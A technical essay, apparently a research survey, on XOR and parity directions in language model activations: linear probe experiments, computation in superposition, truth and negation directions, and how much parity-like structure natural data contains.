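Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true. If the training set contains eight of the ten, including all five true ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. It then gets the remaining two wrong, since both are false. Because the full data set is balanced, an accidental pattern in the training set implies the opposite pattern in the test set.

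Negations can have a similar effect. If a statement and its negation are split between the training and test sets, a probe may recognise the city and country from training and repeat the answer it learned. The table shows when that answer would be right.

| Feature | Value for the negated statement | Effect of remembering the city and country |
|---|---|---|
| True | Opposite | Lowers accuracy |
| Alice⊕not | Opposite | Lowers accuracy |
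| Alice⊕true | Opposite | Lowers accuracy |
| Not⊕true | Same | Raises accuracy |

The nearly perfect scores for the two XORs that involve "Alice" therefore can't come from this kind of memory. The score for the XOR of "not" and truth could come from it, at least in part, but this is also the XOR that a model is most likely to compute as part of its ordinary task.

Marks reran the probes on 10,000 inputs made from random text to check that the scores far below 50% would disappear with more data. Another reader proposed sampling the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from the full data. This removes the dependence between the two sets but allows some statements to appear in both.

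### Later models and larger XORs

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment on a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation of the finding based on a small artificial network, but does not repeat the test on a language model. The positive evidence therefore comes mostly from Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, released in 2023, and the older Chinchilla.

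The number of feature pairs is also small. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence of a linear representation for one feature does not establish one for another, and the same caution applies to XORs. The results show that a large language model can contain linearly readable XORs with no apparent purpose, but they don't show how common these are among all possible pairs.

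Direct tests of three-way XORs also seem to be missing. Marks described his experiments as being about two-way XORs, but one can count as a three-way XOR if the basic features are "Alice", "not", and whether the city is in the country named. Truth is the XOR of the last two, so the XOR of "Alice" and truth combines all three. But the model probably represents truth as a separate feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about XORs of three unrelated features.

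A proper test would need a higher baseline than 75%. With three balanced features, a linear probe that has access only to the separate features can reach 75% on their three-way XOR. If the features are written as +1 and −1, it does this by predicting the opposite of the majority value. If the probe also has access to the three two-way XORs, as the results for LLaMA-2-13B suggest it might, it can get seven of the eight combinations right, so only a score above 87.5% would show that the activations contain the three-way XOR itself.

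## Why XOR directions appear, and what they do to linear probes

People discussing Marks's post proposed two kinds of explanation for the XORs he found. An XOR direction could be a by-product of calculations the model performs for other reasons, or training could favour XORs because they are useful to later layers. Shah expects both to be partly right.

### How XOR follows from any nonlinear combination

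Any function of two bits can take the form

f = α + βa + γb + δab

with δ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0). This last number measures how much the effect of a depends on b. If δ is not zero, rearranging gives ab, and therefore the XOR:

a⊕b = a + b − 2(f − α − βa − γb)/δ

A linear probe with access to two bits a and b, and to a Boolean function f of them, can read a⊕b for ten of the sixteen possible functions. For example, if f is "a or b", then a⊕b = 2(a or b) − a − b. The six exceptions are the two constants, a, b, and the negations of a and b.

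The function f doesn't have to be Boolean. Suppose a unit's output u is a + b − ½ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Then u is 0 when neither feature is present, ½ when only one is, and 1½ when both are. Adding a raises u by ½ if b is absent and by 1 if b is present, so δ is ½. In this case, a⊕b = 3a + 3b − 4u.

However, the activations must contain the numerical value of f. A probe with access only to a and b can classify "a and b" by checking whether a + b is above 1½, but it can't classify the XOR. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two kinds of linear representation. In the weak kind, some direction gives every positive example a higher score than every negative one. In the strong kind, the score is within a small error ε of the feature's value, 0 or 1, on every input. Only the strong kind lets a probe add and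 subtract features as in the formula.

### XOR as a by-product

One reader of Marks's post suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, rather than computing the XOR separately. For example, an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among earlier tokens, so a head that collects information about both features may collect less about each when both are present. Units that respond to both features can have a similar effect. These differences may be small, but a probe can detect them if they are consistent.

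This explanation predicts that XOR directions will have low salience, as Marks found. The reader also expected some sign of these directions in small models, but the tests on Pythia-70m provide little support for that.

Marks gave the most weight to a related explanation, in which a probe combines weak signals from many other features. A model has good reason to combine "Michael" with "Jordan", because together they identify a person. It has no such reason to combine "Alice" with "not", but it may compute many features that happen to correlate with that combination. Marks was not entirely satisfied with this explanation, because nearly perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise, and he thought both would be surprising.

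### XOR as a useful feature

Shah's argument for usefulness is that a, b and a⊕b together make every Boolean function of a and b linear. For example:

- a and b = ½(a + b − a⊕b)
- a but not b = ½(a − b + a⊕b)

A later layer can then use whichever function it needs without another nonlinear step. Storing the combination requires a third dimension for two features, which Shah acknowledges a model might not always be able to spare. Storing "a and b" would provide the same benefit, so this benefit explains why a model might store some nonlinear combination, but not why that combination would be XOR.

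It is harder to explain why a model would combine "Alice" with "not". One commenter pointed out that the early layers of a transformer have little information about what later layers will need. The model might therefore compute many combinations in advance and leave most of them unused. If so, XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, and deleting the XORs should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

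Marks replied that such a model must have learned a general procedure for computing XORs, since many of the results are never useful. Something would then have to stop it from combining the XORs with one another into exponentially many larger ones. He also considered whether early layers combine everything and later layers combine only what is needed. This could explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not", both words in the input, but not the XOR of "Alice" and truth, which the model has to compute first.

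### Shuffled and random networks

Marks tested the simplest by-product explanation, that any large network produces XOR directions by chance. He shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter matrix, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept many statistical properties of the weights. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, because each word still had a consistent effect on the activations. But the probe for their XOR didn't beat the 75% baseline. He concluded that chance alone didn't explain the XOR directions.

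The control has two weaknesses. Its train-test split understates some accuracies, including the one for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", so it could have hidden a weak signal. Shuffling also destroys the attention patterns that carry information from the name and the negation to the final full stop, so the two words may have interacted much less than in the trained model. The result is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show whether training creates XORs because they are useful or only strengthens the features that interfere with each other.

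Another reader experimented with networks whose weights were random. Each network passed a list of +1s and −1s through ten blocks of ReLU units, and each block added its output to its input. Linear probes couldn't read the XOR of two entries when all the entries were independent, but they could when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list.

A limit on linear probes helps explain the difference. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the share of an XOR's variance that a linear probe can explain, added up over all pairs of independent fair bits, can't exceed the number of activations. With 1,000 activations, this gives:

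| Input | Number of pairs | Average share of each XOR's variance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent bits | 499,500 | 0.2% |
| 20 copies of the same 50 bits | 1,225 | 82% |

The reader noted that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not enough to explain Marks's results. The limit could explain why XORs might be easier to find in short statements about cities than in product reviews. Far fewer features vary in the short statements, so fewer combinations have to share the same dimensions.

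### Computation in superposition

Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This works if the features are sparse (only a few are active at once), because their directions can then overlap slightly without causing many errors. Hänni and colleagues asked whether a network can also compute with features in superposition. Their main example is the "Universal AND" task, in which one layer has to compute the AND of every pair of inputs.

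They prove that a wide enough layer of ReLU units with random Gaussian weights already does this for sparse inputs. To read "a and b", a probe divides the units into those whose weights for a and b have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. It then subtracts the average output of the second group from that of the first. For weights with a standard deviation of 1 and no other active inputs, the averages are:

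| Active inputs | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives "a and b", from which the probe can compute the XOR if a and b are also available individually. Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks as the probe averages over more units. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks found XORs that there was no reason for the model to compute.

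The theorem does not conflict with the random-network experiment, because it requires sparse inputs and the inputs in that experiment were all +1 or −1. We can also learn little from it about networks of realistic size. For a version with specially chosen weights, the proof uses a number of units proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where m is the number of inputs and ε is the error. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 20 million units, ignoring the constant factor.

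Small trained networks do much better than this. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, to output the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The network had 1,000 hidden units, too few for one per pair, and every unit contributed to every output. Each unit's input weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, in an apparently random pattern.

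For any pair of inputs, this creates four groups of units. The next table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's weight positive | Only b's weight positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

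The four columns are linearly independent, so every function of a and b is a weighted sum of them. For the XOR, the weights are 0, 6.67, 6.67 and −13.33. The training task did not require XORs, yet a probe can read them as easily as any other weighted sum of the groups, apart from the noise.

Newgas also froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output layer. The read-outs followed a similar pattern, which supports the by-product explanation. But the circuit depends on sparse inputs. With 100 inputs, training tended to produce much cruder solutions once about ten were active at a time.

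Results from such models can be misleading. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues re-examined a different toy model, which appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 units. They found that the model mixed its inputs through a noisy connection, and concluded that it probably wasn't computing in superposition.

### Truth and negation

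The XOR of truth and negation is the best example of an XOR with an obvious use. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied it while looking for a way to detect false statements from a model's activations. They wrote truth as τ, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and polarity as p, which is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They then approximated the activations as

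activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. t_P is an XOR direction because τp is a product of two ±1 values.

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | Product, τp |
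|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Bhopal is not in India. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The Spanish word "dos" means "enemy". | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". | +1 | −1 | −1 |

As with Marks's city statements, the product is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the word "not".

This XOR is salient. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of the true and false statements separately in each data set, to remove variation unrelated to truth. The first two principal components of these averages accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance and matched t_G and t_P almost exactly. In the raw activations, they accounted for only about 10% of the variance. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in several models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

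The two directions explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones in earlier studies. When p is always +1, true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe learns roughly that direction. Negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's score for a true negated statement, relative to the topic average, is then

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

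If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem. An ordinary linear classifier trained this way reached 94.6% accuracy on topics absent from training, about the same as the 93.9% for a method Bürger and colleagues designed to separate the two directions.

### Why XOR directions should stop probes from generalising

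Marks argued that XOR directions should cause the same kind of failure with any unrelated feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b is always 0. In that data, a and a⊕b are identical, so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. If b is always 1 in the test data, a⊕b is the opposite of a, and the two parts of the probe push its output in opposite directions.

The size of the effect depends on the relative salience of the two directions. Suppose they are orthogonal, and let r be the distance that the activations move along the XOR direction when a changes, divided by the distance they move along a's own direction. In training, the two classes differ along (1, r), which is also the direction the probe learns. In the test, they differ along (1, −r). The margin is the distance between an example and the probe's dividing line, so the test margin as a share of the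 training margin is

(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

With equal salience, this share is zero, and the probe scores 50%. If the XOR direction has half the salience, the share is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 60%. Every case is still on the correct side of the line, so the probe makes no mistakes on noiseless activations. With noise, the smaller margin leads to more mistakes. The last column below assumes Gaussian noise that limits training accuracy to 99%.

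| Salience of the XOR direction, relative to a | Test margin as a share of training margin | Test accuracy without noise | Test accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 92% |
| 25% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

Real probes usually get worse gradually as the test data become less like the training data. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob", but probes transferred much less well from affirmative to negated statements. The calculation predicts this pattern if the XOR of truth and the name has low salience and the XOR of truth and negation has high salience.

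Low salience protects a probe less when many features change at once. If k features are constant in training and all change in the test, and each has an XOR direction of relative salience r, the share becomes (1 − kr²)/(1 + kr²). The probe drops to chance with four changes if r is 0.5, and with 100 if r is 0.1. Probes often work on data quite different from their training data, which is evidence that most XOR directions have very low salience, or that models have far fewer of them than the strongest version of Marks's claim implies.

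Newgas offers another reason for probes to favour basic features. In his network, reading the basic feature *a* requires total weights of 4, 2.67, −4 and −2.67 for the four groups of units. Reading the XOR requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour *a* over the XOR. He notes that a different penalty can reverse this preference for some settings of the network.

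Shah didn't consider the problem fundamentally new. A probe that learns a⊕b instead of a has picked up a spurious correlation, and researchers already know that a feature that never varies in training can cause problems when it varies later. Marks agreed with this description but thought the number of possible correlations mattered. A researcher can include both affirmative and negated statements in the training data, but can't vary every feature a language model represents and every combination of those features.

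### Testing whether salience falls

Shah suggested that salience falls as XORs combine more features. If XORs are by-products, those that combine more features are less likely to arise by accident. If XORs are useful, larger combinations are usually less useful than small ones, so training strengthens their representations less. Either way, a model could have noticeable XORs of pairs without having exponentially many noticeable XORs of larger sets. Marks also considered whether models distinguish basic features from combinations and make the basic ones more salient, but he thought this was too neat to be likely.

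A researcher could test this suggestion by writing short texts that vary in four unrelated ways, with all sixteen combinations equally common. They would code each feature as +1 or −1, multiply each text's activations by the product of the features in a chosen set, and average over the texts. This is the Fourier coefficient calculation from earlier, applied to every activation at once. The length of the resulting vector measures the salience of the XOR of the features in that set, and repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much of the length is noise.

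The experiment would compare four basic features with the XORs of six pairs, four triples and all four features together. If Shah's suggestion is right, the vectors should get shorter as more features are combined, so it would be wrong if triples were as salient as pairs. To separate the two explanations, the experiment should also include combinations with a natural meaning. If usefulness matters, those should stand out from arbitrary combinations of the same size, as the XOR of truth and negation appears to. The comparison would need many examples of each type, because a few XORs could be salient for unrelated reasons.

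### Whether models use XOR directions

A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses a feature, so the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) recommends changing the representation and measuring the effect on the model's performance. Hänni and colleagues point out that their theorem is a specific reason for caution, since even a random layer makes many unused ANDs readable.

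The terminology can hide this difference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates linear representation from linear accessibility by giving each feature one vector that represents it in the activations and another that a probe uses to read it. An XOR that is only a side effect of how the model represents other features is still linearly accessible.

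Causal tests have shown that some small transformers rely on parity, but no one appears to have published such a test for arbitrary XOR directions in a general-purpose language model. Even for truth and negation, Bürger and colleagues left interventions along their two directions to future work.

No ordinary behaviour should depend on the XOR of "Alice" and "not", so a test could create one by prompting the model to say whether exactly one of the two words is present. The researcher would then shift the activations along the XOR direction, leave the directions for "Alice" and "not" unchanged, and see whether the answer reverses. Shifts of the same size in random directions would provide a control. A reversal would show that the model can use the XOR direction when a task requires it, but not that it normally does.

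Another approach tests how sensitive the model is to a direction, without needing a task. Hänni and colleagues predict that networks computing in superposition must correct small errors, which would otherwise build up across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reasoned that such a network should respond more to a change along a feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of two features.

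They rotated activations in an early layer towards different directions and recorded the angle at which the activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. For each pair of directions, they also tested mixtures. If x and y are the two components of the smallest mixed change that has this effect, each divided by the change needed along that direction alone, the results fit the curve

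xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

An exponent p of 2 means that neither direction is special compared with mixtures of the two. A larger p means that mixtures need a bigger change. These are the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google:

| Type of direction | Average p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| Common features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features | 2.28 |
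| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, but the effect is small. Even at an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture needs a change only about 6% larger than a single direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that imprecise directions would lower the exponent. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately inaccurate ones. They also acknowledge that something other than error correction could explain the model's robustness to small changes.

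They did not report results for XOR directions, but the same method could test them. If the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is an unused by-product, its exponent should be close to 2, and the exponents for the two separate features should be higher. A high exponent for the XOR would suggest that the model treats it as a feature, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents in preliminary experiments, they found some that otherwise did not behave like features.

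## How much parity-like structure natural data contains

A learner that misses isolated parities loses little if natural data rarely contains them. A parity is isolated when no smaller combination of its bits helps predict the answer. Checking for isolated parities directly is practical only for small combinations, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size. Researchers have instead measured related properties, such as how easily small changes to a sentence alter its label and how much a trained model's output depends on combinations of words.

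### Sensitivity of language tasks

Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, since flipping any one of its bits changes the answer. If people can change most parts of a text without affecting its label, the label can't be a large parity of those parts. For uniform bits and outputs of ±1, the average sensitivity is also the average order of the function's Fourier terms, weighted by their squared coefficients:

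average sensitivity = Σ |S| × f̂(S)²

Average sensitivity is 20 for a parity of 20 bits and 1.5 for a majority vote of three. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes similar links between sensitivity and other measures of complexity, such as decision tree depth.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the idea to text. Random word changes would produce sentences nobody writes, so they used a language model, XLNet, to suggest ten plausible replacements for each chosen part of a text. For most tasks, a second model, RoBERTa, then scored each new version between −1 and 1. The variance of these scores measures how sensitive the label is to that part. Block sensitivity is the largest total variance that can be obtained by dividing the text into non-overlapping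 parts. For a parity of n uniform bits, block sensitivity equals n.

Their examples include the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". All ten replacements for "seductive" left the review positive, because the other adjectives carry the same information. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing "funny" with "bleak" reversed the label. The first review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, and the second has 1.88.

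Among 15 language tasks, the simple text classification tasks had low sensitivity, mostly below three. Their sensitivity rose with length for very short texts and then levelled off, whereas a parity's sensitivity would keep rising. The three tasks with the highest average sensitivity require more reasoning: deciding whether one text implies another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and what a pronoun refers to.

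High sensitivity doesn't necessarily indicate a parity. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple implies that he worked there, and changing any of five phrases can break the implication. This is closer to an AND, which requires every condition to hold. An AND is very sensitive when they all do, but each condition alone still provides a clue to the answer. Low sensitivity doesn't rule out small parities either, since the XOR of two phrases has a sensitivity of only 2.

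The estimates are lower bounds, because testing every part of a long text would take too long. For 20 short reviews, Hahn and colleagues tested every part, which raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59. They also repeated some measurements with human labels and again found higher sensitivity for implication than for sentiment. But people can do all of these tasks, so we can learn little from the results about combinations in nature that people don't notice.

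### Interactions between words and sentences

Fourier coefficients can separate the effects of single words from those of combinations. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) treat each word or sentence of an input as a bit that indicates whether it is visible or masked. They run a language model on many masked versions of the input and estimate how the model's output correlates with parities of these bits.

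One of their examples is "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the sentiment from positive to negative. If masking "fails" did the same, and masking both left it positive, the sentiment would be an XOR of the two masks, and each word's individual coefficient would be zero.

SPEX finds large coefficients without testing every combination:

1. It runs the model on a structured set of masks, typically 256. The Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each containing many of the original coefficients.
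2. It looks for sums that contain only one large coefficient.
3. It repeats the measurement after switching some words between visible and masked in every version. This reverses the sign of the coefficient if an odd number of the switched words belong to its set.
4. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set. An error-correcting code keeps the number of repeats roughly proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

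SPEX can find an isolated parity because it chooses its own inputs. A network trained on ordinary text can't choose its inputs, so a combination that SPEX finds easily may still be very hard for the network to learn.

For short inputs, Kang and colleagues also fitted every combination up to a given order. The table shows the share of the output's variation that each fit explains and, for comparison, exact values for two simple functions.

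| Output | Single parts only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Questions about 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| AND of three inputs | 43% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The sentiment scores came from DistilBERT, a small language model, and depended mostly on individual words. The questions came from HotpotQA, a data set in which an answer can require sentences from several Wikipedia articles. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its output depended much more on combinations of sentences. The remaining 16% probably comes mainly from groups of five or more sentences, since the inputs were short enough for a fairly accurate fit. Single sentences still explain a substantial part of the output, as they would for an AND.

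In reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, only about 82 SPEX coefficients explained 71% of the variation on average, compared with 59% for single words alone. Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions involve fewer than five parts. But they set the error-correcting code to handle about five, so SPEX would usually miss larger interactions. A typical test also masks about half the words, so the inputs are very different from ordinary text.

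*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely approximate a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports similar sparsity, but its theoretical explanation assumes that interactions above a certain order vanish, so it isn't evidence that they do. Sparsity also isn't evidence against parity, because a single parity function has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient.

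### How often large interactions contain smaller ones

An interaction among many words is easier to learn if some of its subsets also matter, as in a staircase. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured how often this happens. They took the largest Fourier coefficients of a model's output and calculated two rates:

- The direct subset rate removes one member at a time from each set and averages the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list.
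- The staircase rate is the share of sets that someone could build up one member at a time, with every intermediate set on the list.

| Largest terms | Direct subset rate | Staircase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ | 71% | 100% |
| Constant, x₁x₂x₃ | 50% | 50% |

Butler and colleagues applied these measures to 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The direct subset rate was above 80%, and the staircase rate was nearly 100%.

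The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single-word term always counts as a success if the constant is on the list. If 85 of the 100 largest terms were the constant and single words, and the other 15 were isolated triples, both rates would be 85%. The nearly perfect staircase rate is much better evidence, since it allows very few isolated terms. They used SPEX to find the terms, so the result doesn't depend on a method that needs smaller interactions to find larger ones.

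However, these rates come from DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Butler and colleagues don't report them for HotpotQA, where combinations matter more. SPEX also explained only a little over 90% of the variation in these tests, and the unexplained part could include isolated terms.

*ProxySPEX* is designed mainly to reduce the number of times a researcher has to run the model. It fits decision trees to the masked outputs and then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good fit, and it fit the outputs better than a linear model did on four data sets, including HotpotQA.

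But decision trees are poor at finding isolated parities. A tree normally chooses the split that reduces its error most, and for an isolated parity no single split reduces the error at all. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random five-way interactions, with no smaller ones, and the trees fitted it poorly. The trees' success on real data shows that much of the data's structure is hierarchical, but they could easily have missed isolated interactions.

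### The order in which networks learn

Training experiments show that natural data contains many useful low-order patterns. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained copies with the same starting weights on artificial versions of the data, and tested all the networks on real photographs.

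| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Each class's average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | Some higher-order patterns as well | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More accurate higher-order patterns | About 2,000 |

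For the first 50 steps, the network therefore gained nothing from patterns of three or more pixels. The Gaussian images keep only the averages and pairwise correlations of each class. This preserves the difference between classes defined by the XOR of two uniform bits, because the bits have a correlation of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The difference is lost when the class is a parity of three such bits, because all the averages and pairwise correlations are then the same in both classes.

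In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted the pixel values of each image to match the distribution for another class. This can give a photograph of a dog the colours typical of a goldfish while leaving the dog clearly visible. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the altered images to the other class.

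Another test used artificial images that matched the average and pairwise correlations of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these images well early in training but less well later, as the networks came to rely on higher-order patterns. The amount of information in the simple statistics varied between data sets. The artificial handwritten digits were clearly recognisable, but the CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like the objects they were supposed to show.

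Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of token sequences are equivalent to statistical moments. For example, the frequency of "New York" is the average of a product of two indicators, one for "New" in the first position and one for "York" in the second. They tested Pythia models on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and pairs. The models' loss on this text fell and then rose, as it did for images, but fell again later when the models became able to learn the artificial patterns from the input itself.

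More recent work supports the same order of learning. *Position* (2026) describes 2025 studies in which language models' predictions followed the frequencies of single tokens very early in training, and a part of the network that predicts from pairs of tokens also appeared early. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that networks that remove noise from images are biased towards simple statistics. Bardone and Goldt reported in 2024 that correlations between latent variables can help networks learn higher-order patterns faster, much as correlated inputs help a network learn parity.

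These experiments can't separate the effects of the networks' inductive biases from the effects of the data. *Position* suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may make simple patterns the most frequent. The experiments also reveal only patterns that the networks eventually learn, so a parity that a network never learns would have no effect on the order of learning.

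### Synergy between attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy directly inside language models. It recorded the activations of attention heads while the models processed prompts from six task categories. It then ranked the heads by synergy relative to redundancy, using a version of partial information decomposition that tracks information over time. Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones.

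*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that the method examines heads in pairs because a full decomposition is impractical. The number of parts in a standard decomposition rises from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 7,579 for five. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has about 524,000 pairs but 178 million triples. The method would miss information that appeared only in the parity of three heads, because every pair would give zero.

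Another difficulty is that researchers use different measures of interaction. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the effect on its accuracy on history questions. The share of this effect that came from interactions increased towards the final layers, where the other study found mostly redundancy. The results are compatible because redundant heads also interact. If either of two heads is enough for a correct answer, the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present.

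Synergy between heads is also only indirect evidence about the data. A model may combine features that are each useful on their own, and it may compute combinations that the task doesn't require.

### The argument from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) gives a reason to expect few high-order patterns. It argues that symmetry and locality in physics favour simple probability distributions. In physics, a system's probability distribution often takes the form

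P(x) ∝ e^(−H(x))

where H, the Hamiltonian, is the energy of a state in suitable units. In many systems, H is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, often neighbouring ones. For example, a simple model of a magnet has terms for pairs of adjacent atoms. A direct preference for even parity among 20 variables would require a single term that contains all 20, which would be very unusual.

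This is a good reason to doubt that large parities are common as basic laws. It's weaker evidence about the data that people collect, because observers usually don't see every variable. Consider a system of ±1 variables with

H = −J(x₁x₂h₁ + h₁x₃h₂ + h₂x₄y)

If J is large, the system almost always satisfies h₁ = x₁x₂, h₂ = h₁x₃ and y = h₂x₄. Each term involves only three variables, but together they make y the parity of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Someone who can't observe h₁ and h₂ will find a pattern only in all five remaining variables together. This can also happen over time, as in the chaotic gas discussed earlier, where simple collisions spread information across combinations of digits. So local laws allow isolated parities but don't make them likely.

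### Ciphers, checksums and genes

Computers produce exact parities by design. In the simplest perfectly secure cipher, each bit of the encrypted message is the XOR of a message bit and a random key bit. An observer without the key learns nothing about the original message from the encrypted one, and so loses nothing by ignoring the relationship between the two.

Checksums appear in ordinary text. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, depends on the other twelve. Their weighted sum, with weights alternating between 1 and 3, plus the last digit must be a multiple of ten. If one of the twelve is equally likely to be any digit, the last digit can't be predicted from the other eleven better than by chance. A language model that hadn't learned this rule would have to guess the last digit, which would add about 3.3 bits to its loss on each ISBN. Those bits are a tiny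 share of the information in most documents, but the error would matter to someone using the model to check book numbers.

Interactions between genes can also resemble XOR. Suppose a trait appears only when a person has exactly one of two genetic variants, and the variants are independent. If half the population has the second variant, the first variant alone gives no information about the trait. But if only 10% have the second variant, the trait appears in 90% of people with the first variant and 10% of those without it. The first variant then seems to cause the trait almost by itself. This is the same kind of clue that biased inputs give, as described earlier.

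### Why failure to find parity is weak evidence

Examining a trained model can reveal only the interactions it has learned. In Hahn and colleagues' work, an LSTM performed at chance when judging whether one text implies another. Its estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input, although results from the stronger RoBERTa model showed that the task is highly sensitive. A researcher with only the LSTM might have concluded that the task had no complex structure.

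They also trained LSTMs on artificial functions of 7, 10 or 15 bits whose Fourier terms were all of similar order. The networks learned the low-order functions perfectly, but after 100,000 steps they did little better than chance on the high-order ones. The training examples were drawn from all possible inputs, so the networks only had to fit the functions, without generalising to new inputs.

A parity's effects look like random noise to a model that hasn't learned it. But the model's error limits how much parity structure it can be missing. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, learning every remaining parity could correct at most the other 5% of cases. This limit is much less useful for text prediction, where a lot of uncertainty remains and nobody knows how much of it is truly random.

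Researchers could measure the bias by adding parities of known size to real data and counting how many a method finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an isolated parity is present, and the method never reports one that isn't there. A failed search lowers that chance to about 5% if the method finds 95% of the parities that exist, but only to about 49% if it finds 5% of them.
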